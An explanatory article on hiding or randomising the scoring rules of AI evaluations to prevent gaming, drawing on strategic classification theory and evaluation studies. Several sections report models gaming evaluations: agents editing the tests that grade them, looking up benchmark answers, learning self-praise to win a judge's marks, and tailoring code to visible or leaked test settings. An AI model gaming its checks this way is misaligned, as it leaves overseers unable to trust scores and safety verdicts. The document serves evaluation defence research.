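# Secret and randomised scoring functions as a defence against gaming of AI evaluations

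## What is a scoring function, and which parts of it can be hidden or randomised?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator (a government institute, a company or a non-profit) gives a model a set of tasks, records what the model does and reduces the record to a score, which may be a number, a grade or a verdict of pass or fail. The scoring function is the whole rule for turning the record into the score. A developer who knows this rule can often game the evaluation, which means raising the score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. One defence is secret scoring, in which the evaluator uses one fixed scoring function and does not show it to the developer. Another is randomised scoring, in which the evaluator waits until the developer has committed to a model and then draws the scoring function at random from a set of candidates called the scoring family, which may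 be public.

The result can matter a great deal. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Journalists and policy analysts see the scores on leaderboards that mostly give a final figure and little of the evidence behind it, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026).

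### From transcripts to a published number

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for testing how models behave under temptation, makes most of the steps visible. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to assess whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The evaluator writes a short scenario. In one, the model under test works as a hospital's clinical assistant and has access to its own monitoring settings. It reads in a memo that administrators shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. A second model, the auditor, plays the humans and simulates the software, and the record of the exchange is called the transcript.

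Scoring begins with the judge, the person or language model that decides whether the behaviour meets a criterion. Petri's judge is a language model that marks each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. In Anthropic's first trial, 111 scenarios and five auditor models produced 555 transcripts for each model under test. Five judge models each graded every transcript, giving 2,775 gradings per tested model, and Anthropic published the average for each dimension. It advises using these averages to compare models, because many of the scenarios are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored.

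Other evaluations use a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a single response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. For each criterion *i* the judge returns a verdict sᵢ, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ is positive for something the evaluator wants and negative for a fault. Then

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

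with anything below 0 counted as 0. Because the formula adds things up, a response that misses the one critical criterion can win back the lost points on easier ones.

Designers often set the weights by hand, but they can also learn them from data. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists weights fitted to people's preferences, weights derived from correlations among the criteria and weights that change during training. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which proposes a reliability score for language models in finance, recommends as the most rigorous method logging which outputs human reviewers accept or reject, then regressing those decisions on the model's marks. The stated weights do not fully determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that a judge giving graded scores may separate good from bad widely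 on one criterion and narrowly on another, so that two criteria of equal weight contribute unequally. An evaluator who publishes the weights but withholds the judge therefore still hides part of what determines each criterion's influence.

The next step is to combine scores across behaviours. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, takes a weighted sum of three scores: whether the agent prevented the harmful outcome, whether it recognised the danger, and whether it still did the user's legitimate task. Preventing harm has the largest weight. The last step is to set the pass mark or grade boundary, which can involve more than one threshold. For high-stakes work, the finance score's suggested thresholds are an overall mark of at least 4 out of 5 and no dimension below 3, so that a good average cannot offset one serious failure.

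### The same two models under two sets of weights

Suppose an evaluator has scored two models out of 100 on honesty, refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of sabotage, and has to choose between two sets of weights for combining the scores.

| | Honesty | Refusal | Avoidance of sabotage | Score with weights 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 81 | 72 |
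| Model B | 70 | 75 | 90 | 75.5 | 81.5 |

Model A's first score is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 81, and the other three scores are calculated the same way. A leads under the first set of weights and B under the second, though neither model has changed. With a pass mark of 75, A passes under the first set and fails under the second. If the weight on refusal stays at 0.3, the leader changes when the weight on sabotage passes 0.31. If one model were better on all three behaviours, it would lead under any choice of positive weights.

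A developer who knows the weights can also see which improvements would raise the total most. Ten more points on honesty add 5 to the total under the first set of weights and 2 under the second, while ten more on sabotage add 2 under the first and 5 under the second.

Changing the weights is more likely to reorder real models when their scores are close. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on running an online shop, recomputed its ranking of seven models under two alternative sets of weights. The top four and last place did not change, but the weighting that favoured reliability swapped the fifth and sixth models, Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.552) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.538). Changing the aggregation rule can have a larger effect. Emmerson and colleagues scored 18 models on safety, once by the average over several versions of each test item and once by the worst result on each item. Llama 3.1 8B was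 just ahead of Gemma 4 31B on the average (72.42 to 72.35) but far behind on the worst case (35.83 to 50.28). In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked models by which of two answers people preferred, then let clinicians' ratings of harm and accuracy override the preference, which materially changed the order.

### Hiding the questions is a separate matter

Most of the secrecy in AI evaluation concerns the test questions. The US standards institute NIST (2026) has begun to test models on data that it keeps from their developers, but it scores all participants the same way and publishes the metric with each result. Google DeepMind (2026) has taken part in a pilot that uses secure hardware to keep an outside evaluator's prompts from the model's owner. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini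 2.5 Flash-Lite and the prompts were unreleased ones from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Such measures stop a developer from memorising the answers, but a developer who knows the criteria and the judge can still write similar questions and train on the judge's marks.

Chatbot Arena applies a fixed scoring rule to questions that keep changing. Visitors to the site type whatever they like, compare two anonymous answers and vote, and a public formula converts the votes into a ranking. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues count the aggregation rule as part of a benchmark's content and argue that the fixed formula encourages developers to optimise for the Arena's voters instead of general quality.

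AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, makes some parts of its scoring function public and hides others. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public written standard for what counts as a violation in 12 categories of hazard. The grade boundaries are also public. A system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses violate the standard. The other grades compare its violation rate with that of a reference built from good small open models. Half the reference rate or less is "Very Good", and three times or more is "Poor". MLCommons hides the official prompts but releases practice prompts to help developers improve. It also keeps confidential which models serve as judges, what data it tuned them on and how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the judges could place them in front of its chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score from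 a system that wasn't perfectly safe.

### Routes to gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people make it a target. A score may agree with the quality it is meant to measure in ordinary cases, but efforts to raise the score favour cases where the two differ.

A developer can game a score simply by having many versions of a model scored and publishing only the best result. Truong and colleagues recount that Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Secrecy alone does not prevent this kind of selection, because the developer needs only the scores, not knowledge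 of the scoring function.

Training against the score is more powerful. Reinforcement learning changes a model so that it produces more of whatever earned a high reward, and in rubric-based training the reward is a rubric score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) set out the method for tasks that have no single right answer. A judge checks each response against the criteria, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. The paper also tested giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall score. The judge then combines the criteria internally, so the evaluator could not publish the exact trade-offs even if it wanted to. The judge used in training, called the proxy judge, is usually cheap to run, and researchers use a stronger gold judge to check whether higher scores reflect higher quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang,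 Hao and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus the judge's biases plus noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term while true quality stalls or falls, as when a model learns to praise its own answers because the judge gives self-praise higher scores.

The model can also game the score during a task, whether or not its developer wants it to. An agent that can run code may find the tests that will grade its work and edit them. NIST has collected such cases, including models that looked up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST considers this cheating because it defeats the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood of the rules. Hiding the scoring weights from the developer doesn't prevent it if the model can open the folder that contains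 the scoring code.

### Who knows what, and when

An evaluator can withhold or randomise each part of the scoring function separately, as AILuminate does with its judges. For simplicity, the table shows the scoring function as one piece.

| Arrangement | What the developer knows when it commits to a model | What the evaluator keeps to itself | What can come out after the score |
|---|---|---|---|
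| Public rule | The whole scoring function | Nothing about the scoring | Everything; anyone with the transcripts and the judge can check the score |
| Secret rule | That a fixed rule exists | The rule | Only the score, if the next model is to face the same rule |
| Public family, private draw | Every candidate and its probability | Nothing yet, since the draw comes later | The candidate drawn, so that outsiders can check the score |
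| Secret family | That there will be a draw | The candidates and their probabilities | The score; naming the candidate drawn exposes one member of the family |

A public family with a private draw is the least familiar of these. The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied a version in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, and Truong and colleagues apply it to AI. If the evaluator used a fair coin to choose between the weights in the worked example, the developer would know both score columns and the pass mark, but not which column would count. Ten more points on honesty would add 3.5 to the score on average, as would ten more on avoidance of sabotage.

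A family of scoring functions can also consist of different judges. Of the five judges in Petri's trial, Anthropic found that o4-mini consistently gave milder marks for misaligned behaviour than the others, and that GPT-5 was systematically milder towards some of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic averaged the five judges' marks, whereas drawing one judge at random would have been randomised scoring. A single judge's marks also vary. When Anthropic had the same judge read the same transcripts twice, the two sets of marks typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. This variation is noise around one rule rather than a random choice between rules, and it leaves the developer's best strategy much the same.

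A scoring function cannot leak before it is drawn, so drawing it late avoids having to keep it secret for months. The evaluator can draw once for a whole round or separately for each model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends applying the same criteria, rubrics and graders to every model being compared. A single draw for the round satisfies that. With separate draws, model A might get 81 and model B 81.5 in the example above, and the near-tie would hide that B trails by 5.5 points under one set of weights and leads by 9.5 under the other.

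## Does hiding the scoring function reduce gaming in theory?

The simplest argument for secret scoring is that a developer cannot optimise for a scoring rule it does not know. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) make this point in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, as part of a wider argument about external testing. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs something the other wants to withhold. The owner wants to keep its model's weights and training data from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to keep its test data, methods and metrics from the owner. They find that most proposals for secure testing protect the owner's privacy but neglect the evaluator's.

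Their example of a metric worth hiding is the true positive rate. For a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, this is the share of dangerous requests that it flags. A developer who knows the filter will be scored this way can make it flag nearly everything. On a test of 100 dangerous and 900 harmless requests, a filter that flags all 1,000 scores 100% but is useless. A developer who did not know which rate would count would have no reason to sacrifice one rate for another. But the evaluator could also prevent this by publishing a metric that subtracts points for false alarms.

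Bucknall and colleagues also compare AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal. The cars' software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. They suggest that Volkswagen could hardly have written this software without detailed knowledge of the test. The comparison supports hiding the test conditions more than hiding the scoring function, since the software would have worked just as well if regulators had kept only the emissions limit secret. AI evaluators also face a harder task than the comparison implies, because AI developers usually know when a test is taking place and control the system that runs it.

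One objection to secrecy is that it prevents developers from giving evaluators useful help. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access to the model, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows.

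A harder problem arises when a developer who does not know the rule guesses it and optimises for the guess. The theory of strategic classification can be used to work out what happens then.

### Strategic classification and the price of opacity

Strategic classification is the study of scoring people or firms who respond to the score. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the standard version in 2016, with a bank and its loan applicants as the typical case. Each applicant has features that the bank can see and a true label, such as whether they would repay. The bank commits to a rule for approving loans. Applicants can then spend money or effort to alter their features, for instance by opening more credit cards, and they do so if approval is worth more to them than what they spend. The bank can predict this and set a stricter rule to allow for it. Hardt and colleagues assumed that applicants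 know the rule, arguing that secrets leak and that outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator and developers. Suppose that a model is adequate if its true quality is at least 70 out of 100, and that gaming can add at most 10 points to its score. If the evaluator publishes a pass mark of 80, a developer whose model is at 72 adds 8 points and passes, while one whose model is at 69 can reach only 79 and fails. The published mark sorts every model correctly. Now suppose the evaluator hides the mark, and the developer with the model at 72 guesses that it is 70. The developer sees no need to add points, so the model fails even though it is adequate.

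The table extends this to fifty developers, one at each whole number from 50 to 99. Thirty of them are adequate. Except where noted in the table, each developer adds just enough points to reach the mark it expects, if that takes no more than 10 points.

| Real pass mark | What developers do | Adequate models that fail | Inadequate models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, published | Aim at 80 | 0 | 0 |
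| 80, hidden | Aim at 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 80, hidden | Aim at 79 | 10 | 0 |
| 80, hidden | Aim at 83 | 3 | 0 |
| 80, hidden | All add the full 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| 70, published | Aim at 70 | 0 | 10 |
| 70, hidden | Nobody games | 0 | 0 |

Guessing one point too low does as much damage as guessing ten points too low, because either way all ten developers between 70 and 79 stop short of 80. Hiding the mark does no harm if every developer still games to the limit, and it works perfectly with a mark of 70 if secrecy stops gaming altogether. But the evaluator has to choose between 70 and 80 without knowing how developers will react, and hiding the mark makes their reaction harder to predict.

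Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the damage by the price of opacity. Write f for the real rule, f̂ for the developers' guess, and err(f, g) for the share of developers that the evaluator misjudges when it applies f and they respond to g. Then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

A positive price means disclosure gives fewer errors. With a hidden mark of 80 and a guess of 70, the price is 10/50 − 0 = 0.2.

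They also prove a condition under which the price must be positive, and the reasoning is short. A developer who knows the rule passes whenever passing is worth the cost. Hiding the rule can therefore turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. Let E be the share of developers for whom it does so, and let B be the share who are in that group and inadequate. Each adequate developer in the group is a new error, and each inadequate one is an error removed, so

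price of opacity = (E − B) − B = E − 2B.

Every case counted in B was already an error under disclosure, so B is at most err(f, f). The price is therefore positive whenever E is more than twice err(f, f). Disclosure is safest when the published rule already makes few errors. If the published rule lets many inadequate models through, secrecy may remove more errors than it adds. In the table, hiding a mark of 70 has a price of −0.2 if doing so stops all gaming.

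Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 real loan requests with simulated borrowers, who learned the bank's rule from a sample of its past decisions. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 when each borrower saw 4,096 decisions. With 1,024 decisions each, most of the borrowers who changed their features did so in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough to qualify. In a simpler test with one feature, the loss of accuracy levelled off at about 30 percentage points, even though the borrowers' guessed rule and the real rule gave different decisions for almost nobody. Small mistakes matter because people who game a rule end up close to its boundary, where a guess is most likely to be wrong.

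The harm also fell unevenly, because borrowers who could see few other people's results were more likely to miss out on a loan they deserved. The AI equivalent would be a new company with no earlier scores to learn from, competing against one that has had twenty models graded.

### Telling developers part of the rule

An evaluator can also disclose true but incomplete information about the scoring rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the people being scored all assign the same probabilities to the candidate rules. The evaluator announces a set of candidates that must include the real one. The people being scored then drop the candidates outside the set, rescale the remaining probabilities and choose the action with the best expected result.

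In one of the examples, rescaled here to 100 points, true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the true standard is 95, and a pass is worth the effort of gaming a score up by 50 points. If the evaluator publishes the pass mark, the most accurate choice is 100, but every developer above 50 finds it worthwhile to reach that mark, so only 55% of verdicts are right. Suppose instead that the evaluator uses 100 but confirms only that the mark is either 90 or 100, and developers believe these have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Most developers who game stop at 90, because going on to 100 would take a fifth of the effort a pass is worth and add only a tenth to the chance of passing. The extra effort is worthwhile only for developers already above 95, so only they pass and every verdict is right.

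The evaluator could have said nothing here, since developers already considered only those two marks possible. Cohen and colleagues also give a case in which a partial announcement works better than either silence or full disclosure. On a 100-point scale, the true standard is 30, the real pass mark is 50, and two developers start at 0 and 40. Both believe the mark is 10, 50 or 70, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and each would game its score by up to 100 points for a certain pass. If the evaluator reveals the mark, the developer at 0 raises its score to 50 and wrongly passes. If the evaluator says nothing, that developer raises its score to 70 and also wrongly passes. If the evaluator rules out only 70, the developer at 0 raises its score to just 10 and fails, while the developer at 40 raises its score to 50 and correctly passes.

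These results assume that developers hold a mistaken belief, that the evaluator knows about it, and that developers take the announcement at face value. A company that understood the evaluator's aims might wonder why the evaluator had mentioned 100 at all, and after one round of unexpected failures everyone would revise their beliefs. Even when the evaluator knows what developers believe, finding the best announcement can be computationally intractable (NP-hard), although Cohen and colleagues give a fast method for the case where developers consider every candidate equally likely.

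Their result on the two kinds of error requires much weaker assumptions. It holds for any shared belief about a pass mark on a single scale, provided the real mark is at or above the true standard. Keeping the mark secret never passes more inadequate candidates than fully disclosing it, and no other announcement fails fewer adequate candidates than full disclosure does. An evaluator who mainly fears passing a dangerous model therefore has more reason to keep the mark secret than one who mainly fears rejecting a good one. Publishing a higher mark would often give the same protection, unless the mark is already at the top of the scale, as in the first example.

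In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the people being scored know only a set of possible rules, with no probabilities attached. They assume the worst case, so they change their features only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. The evaluator chooses the real rule and the decoys together. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with one published rule, 94.5% with two candidates and 99.2% with three. On US survey data about employment, with simulated responses, accuracy rose as more ambiguity was allowed, then levelled off because the method stopped using the additional ambiguity.

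In the same experiment, they also trained a rule for full disclosure and added the ambiguity afterwards. Its accuracy soon fell to 50%, which is no better than chance on that data. A rule meant for publication is strict to allow for gaming, so if the gaming stops and the rule stays the same, adequate candidates fail. An evaluator that stops publishing its rubric should therefore expect to reset the pass mark too.

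The effect also depends on which part of the scoring function the evaluator hides. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that if the weights are public and only the pass mark is uncertain, the uncertainty has the same effect as making every feature harder to change. This can reduce gaming, but it cannot raise the best accuracy the evaluator could achieve. Uncertainty about the weights can raise it, because a developer then has to do well on several combinations of criteria at once. In both of these models the evaluator chooses the rule deliberately. If the evaluator instead draws it at random with published odds, developers don't have to guess the probabilities.

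### Hiding the current rule but not the old ones

Evaluators usually score repeatedly, and Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study one who is still learning the right rule. In each round the evaluator picks a rule, a candidate alters its features, and the evaluator gives a verdict and finds out whether it was correct. Candidates cannot see the current rule but know all the earlier ones, and they respond to a weighted average of them. Each round that passes multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 almost all the weight is on the previous round's rule, and with γ near 1 all past rules count almost equally.

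The result concerns the mistake bound, the number of wrong verdicts the evaluator may have to give in the worst case. Hiding the current rule, rather than publishing it before candidates respond, multiplies this bound by about 1/(1 − γ) in some cases, which is about 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, it multiplies the bound by k_in, the largest number of different starting profiles that candidates can disguise as the same one.

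The first factor comes from delay, because candidates keep aiming at the old rules after the evaluator adopts the right one. The evaluator keeps misjudging them until the old rules' weight has faded. Similarly, an AI evaluator who corrected a rubric that had overrated long answers would keep receiving models tuned for length. The second factor comes from confusion, because candidates who misread the rule may alter their features even when they gain nothing by it. The evaluator sees only the altered features and cannot tell which of the k_in profiles they came from, so it learns less from each mistake. This can also happen under a published rule if candidates make pointless changes.

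These are worst-case results. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge every candidate correctly, that the evaluator does not randomise, and that candidates arrive in the order least helpful to the evaluator. It is an open question whether randomising would help. The evaluator also learns after every verdict whether it was correct, whereas someone testing a model for a tendency to sabotage may never learn whether a pass was deserved. The closest match in AI is an evaluator who publishes each rubric after retiring it. The results do not cover rules that stay secret after use, such as the parts of stress-test models that bank supervisors have kept secret.

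### Do AI developers behave like loan applicants?

The worked example is weaker for AI developers, because they often want the highest score they can get, while a loan applicant wants only to pass the threshold. A developer competing for first place on a leaderboard would not stop at 72 just because it believed 70 was enough. It would raise its score as far as it could, leaving open only which criteria it worked on.

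*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six developers dividing their budgets over 40 rounds. A model's score on a benchmark is a weighted sum of six capabilities plus noise. The developers start with a rough estimate of the weights and correct it whenever a score differs from what they predicted. The simulation measures the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfies the users whose needs the benchmark most closely matches. Withholding the test items and the weights narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The effect depended on which capabilities gained credit under the private weights, so a secret rule can still reward the wrong things. Because the simulation hides the items and weights together, it does not isolate the effect of hiding the weights, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses rather than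 predictions.

The worked example also gave every developer the same 10 points of gaming, but real developers differ greatly in money, staff and computing power. Suppose a large company can add 20 points and a small one none. If the published pass mark is 80, the small company's adequate model fails with 72, while the large company's inadequate model has a true quality of 62 but passes with 82. No published mark can sort these two correctly, since it would have to be at most 72 and also above 82. A hidden mark of 70 would sort them correctly, but only if secrecy stopped the large company from gaming. The argument for disclosure is therefore weakest when developers differ most in their ability to game the evaluation.

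The models of Ghalme, Cohen, Hikri, Shao and their co-authors assume that every change is gaming, and this is the assumption that fits AI worst. In these models, changing the features doesn't change the truth about the candidate. An applicant who gets three extra credit cards is no more likely to repay. But training an AI model to refuse harmful requests may produce a model that really does refuse them. If the 10 points in the example are real improvement, the evaluator should publish the true standard of 70. A developer at 65 would then improve to 70 and deserve to pass. If the evaluator hid the standard and that developer guessed 60, it would do nothing, and secrecy would have prevented a real gain in quality.

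Another branch of the theory models both gaming and improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a 2019 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a person can spend effort on either, and both change what the evaluator sees. In a later version with several rounds, improvement carries over to the next round but gaming does not, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. This suggests that evaluators could test an AI system's improvement by changing the judge or the questions and measuring how much of the gain remains.

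Publishing only the best of many submitted versions is clearly gaming, because it does not improve the model. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training on benchmark datasets as manipulation, with a fixed cost for each dataset used. That is right for a model that memorises answers, but less clearly right when the tasks are real work, such as fixing software bugs, because practising them may teach a general skill. Wang, Hao and colleagues split a judge's score into true quality and bias, which implies that training against a rubric usually produces a mixture of real improvement and gaming.

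The effect of secrecy then depends on how it changes the effort needed to game the evaluation relative to the effort needed to improve. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), if gaming takes very little effort, the evaluator may be unable to sustain any incentive to improve, and its best remaining choice is a scheme without one. Gaming a known language-model judge can take as little as teaching the model to praise its own answers. Hiding only the pass mark does little to help, because it discourages improvement as well as gaming. Hiding the whole rubric could make matters worse, since a developer who does not know what the evaluator wants cannot work towards it. Publishing the standard and hiding the judge, as AILuminate does, looks more promising, because a developer can improve its model by following the standard and needs the judge mainly to find and exploit its quirks.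 None of these theoretical models tests that combination, and it would protect the evaluator only if developers could not work out the judge's quirks without access to it.

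## Can a hidden rubric be guessed without seeing any scores?

Secret scoring works only if developers cannot predict what the evaluator has hidden. Even without seeing any scores, a developer knows the task, the purpose of the evaluation and what rubrics usually contain. The developer can also ask a language model to write the rubric, and that model may have been trained on much the same text as the model the evaluator used.

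### Predictable secrets

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this problem "predictable secrets". Evaluators of search engines and similar systems often hold back some human-made material, such as relevance labels, grading rubrics or lists of facts that a good answer should contain. This achieves nothing if a language model can infer the material from the task. A system built on such a model may include the expected points in its answers even if its developer never meant to game the evaluation. The risk is greatest when the test points are simple or follow an obvious pattern, as labels written or structured by a language model often do.

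In some evaluations, a model drafts the criteria and a person checks them. A rubric that a tired assessor approves this way is probably still easy for a model to guess. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong.

In one proposed test, the evaluator asks a model to predict the secret rubric, or calculates the probability the model assigns to the rubric's exact wording. (The wording check can miss a good guess, since the same criterion can be phrased in many ways.) The evaluator then scores every system again with the predicted rubric and compares the new ranking with the original. If the ranking hardly changes, a developer could choose between versions of its model almost as well with the predicted rubric as with the real one.

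A ranking may be stable simply because one system is better in every respect. A ranking that looked stable can also change once systems are optimised for the measure, an example of Goodhart's law. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues show this with UMBRELA, a language-model judge of search results, and the top 60 systems from a 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. UMBRELA and human judges disagreed about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. When the researchers used UMBRELA's marks to reorder each system's results, disagreement rose to 18%. Human judges did rate the reordered results higher, but twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA and only 0.68 to 0.72 with people. An evaluator would therefore learn more by building a system around the predicted rubric and having people check its answers than by looking at whether the ranking is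 stable.

### What a perfect guess is worth

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Insider Knowledge*, for systems that write reports with citations. Their test had 19 report requests and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, human assessors read the relevant documents and wrote a hidden list of questions and answers, usually 10 to 20, without help from a language model. A language-model judge then checked how many of the questions each report answered. The researchers' system, Crucible, wrote its own list of questions from the documents it found and built its report around those questions.

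Some of Crucible's guesses exactly matched hidden questions. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it guessed the question of how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson. Close guesses also earned credit. For example, a sentence written to answer how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost also answered the hidden question of what the lawsuits alleged.

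To find out how much a perfect guess would help, the researchers gave Crucible the hidden questions, and the share it answered rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also used the judge's own prompts to remove sentences the judge would reject, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures. Dietz, Li and colleagues do not believe these scores reflect real achievements. They compared a report from the basic system with one on the same topic from the system with inside knowledge. They could not agree on which had more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the second report's citations more.

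Those gains are an upper limit, since a real guess would cover only some of the criteria. But a model can still score well with a partial guess if it covers the criteria with the most weight. Suppose a rubric has 5 obvious criteria worth 9 points each and 15 obscure ones worth 1 point each. A model that guesses only the obvious criteria, a quarter of the total, can score 45 of the 60 points, or 75%, if it meets them all and loses no points for faults.

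### Guessing from a public menu

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied guessing on tasks whose results a computer can measure exactly. In 65 runs, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for graphics chips on 22 tasks, 10 in scientific computing and 12 in cryptography. Nobody asked the models to game the test. In each round, the model proposed a program, and the test software reported the program's speed and correctness on a few visible settings and kept the program if its score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program on a hidden setting for which the model had never received a result. The secret was a test condition rather than a rubric, but a model can guess either kind of secret from a specification or general knowledge.

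In 53 runs, the final program beat the starting program by at least 5% on the visible settings. In 16 of those runs (30%), the gain did not carry over to the hidden setting. Nine of the 16 programs were tuned to the visible settings, three relied on statistical features of the visible tests, two gave wrong answers in code that the visible settings never used, and two had reached the limits of the hardware. In one cryptography task, Opus 4.7's program ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the visible settings but only 0.90 times as fast on the hidden one.

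The hidden setting caught these programs because the models had not anticipated it. But three of the twelve cryptography specifications revealed the setting by mistake, and for each of the three, at least one model wrote code specifically for it. Those programs passed, so the 30% figure understates how often the models tailored their work to the test.

Gallego then reran the three tasks with and without the line in the specification that named the hidden setting. Four of the nine programs contained code written for that setting when the line was included, and the code disappeared in all four cases when it was removed. The number of programs that passed barely changed (seven with the line, eight without), because most of them worked well on the hidden setting anyway. But one GPT-5.5 program ran 2.31 times as fast as the starting program with the line and 0.68 times as fast without it.

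Removing the disclosure could not stop a model from guessing hidden settings from public standards. One task used 16-byte outputs in the visible settings and 32-byte outputs in the hidden one. GPT-5.5 was not told this, but it wrote code for a range of sizes that included 32 bytes, the usual size in a well-known signature scheme. Gallego counts this as real improvement because GPT-5.5 tuned the code for every size and the program ran 20.8 times as fast on the hidden setting. A model gaming the test could have used the same knowledge to tune only the likely sizes.

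If the most likely hidden value has probability p, a program with special code for L values has at most an L × p chance of covering the right one. Three guesses are certain to succeed when the value is one of three equally likely values from a published standard, but they succeed only 0.003% of the time when it is a size drawn uniformly from 100,000 possibilities. A large range of possible values protects only against programs that recognise particular values. A program can still exploit a broad pattern, such as data being spread evenly, without guessing the hidden value.

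The hidden checks that stayed valid were ones a model could not look up:

- **A different spread of data.** Two programs that ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast on evenly spread data managed only 1.18 and 1.02 times when the data were heavily concentrated.
- **A heavier workload for the same code.** One program went from 2.10 times the starting speed to 0.34 times when the hidden setting used the same routine five times as often.
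- **Calculations that the visible tests never ran.** A Gemini program was 36.5 times as fast on the visible settings but contained a slightly wrong constant that only the hidden setting used.
- **Sizes away from the usual grid.** Models had written special code for powers of two, so hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed them.

The percentages are uncertain because Gallego used one type of chip and usually ran each model once per task. A language model classified the failures, and a second model, working blind, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases.

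### Predicting the judge's verdict

General-purpose rubrics also draw on a small set of criteria. The one in *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) has six: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, following instructions and formatting. Before writing each answer, eleven models, with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters, had to predict whether a judge would grade it "great", "ok" or "bad". They were given the question but not the rubric, although their instructions included a warning that overlong answers counted as very bad. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and the questions covered medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, undergraduate exams and scientific programming.

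Without help, the larger models predicted their grades fairly well, especially those that reason before answering. The smaller ones often did no better than chance, and accuracy varied greatly between subjects. Giving each model a report card with its most common grade in each subject raised average accuracy by 55 percentage points for the small Llama 3.2 1B and by 37 for Llama 3.3 70B, but did not change the average for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 10 points for the smallest model. Training small models on past grades raised average accuracy by up to 52 points. Both aids use earlier scores, so only the unaided predictions show what a model can guess from the question alone.

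Ashley and colleagues also reversed the rubric, so that the judge was supposed to reward factual errors, irrelevance and confusing prose. Predictions made with report cards became less accurate, but most models still beat chance in most subjects. The researchers suggest that the models drew on some sense of their own abilities or of the question's difficulty. A simpler possible explanation is that a single good quality was enough to make an answer "bad" under the reversed rules, so a model whose report card showed only "bad" could keep predicting "bad" without inferring the judge's criteria.

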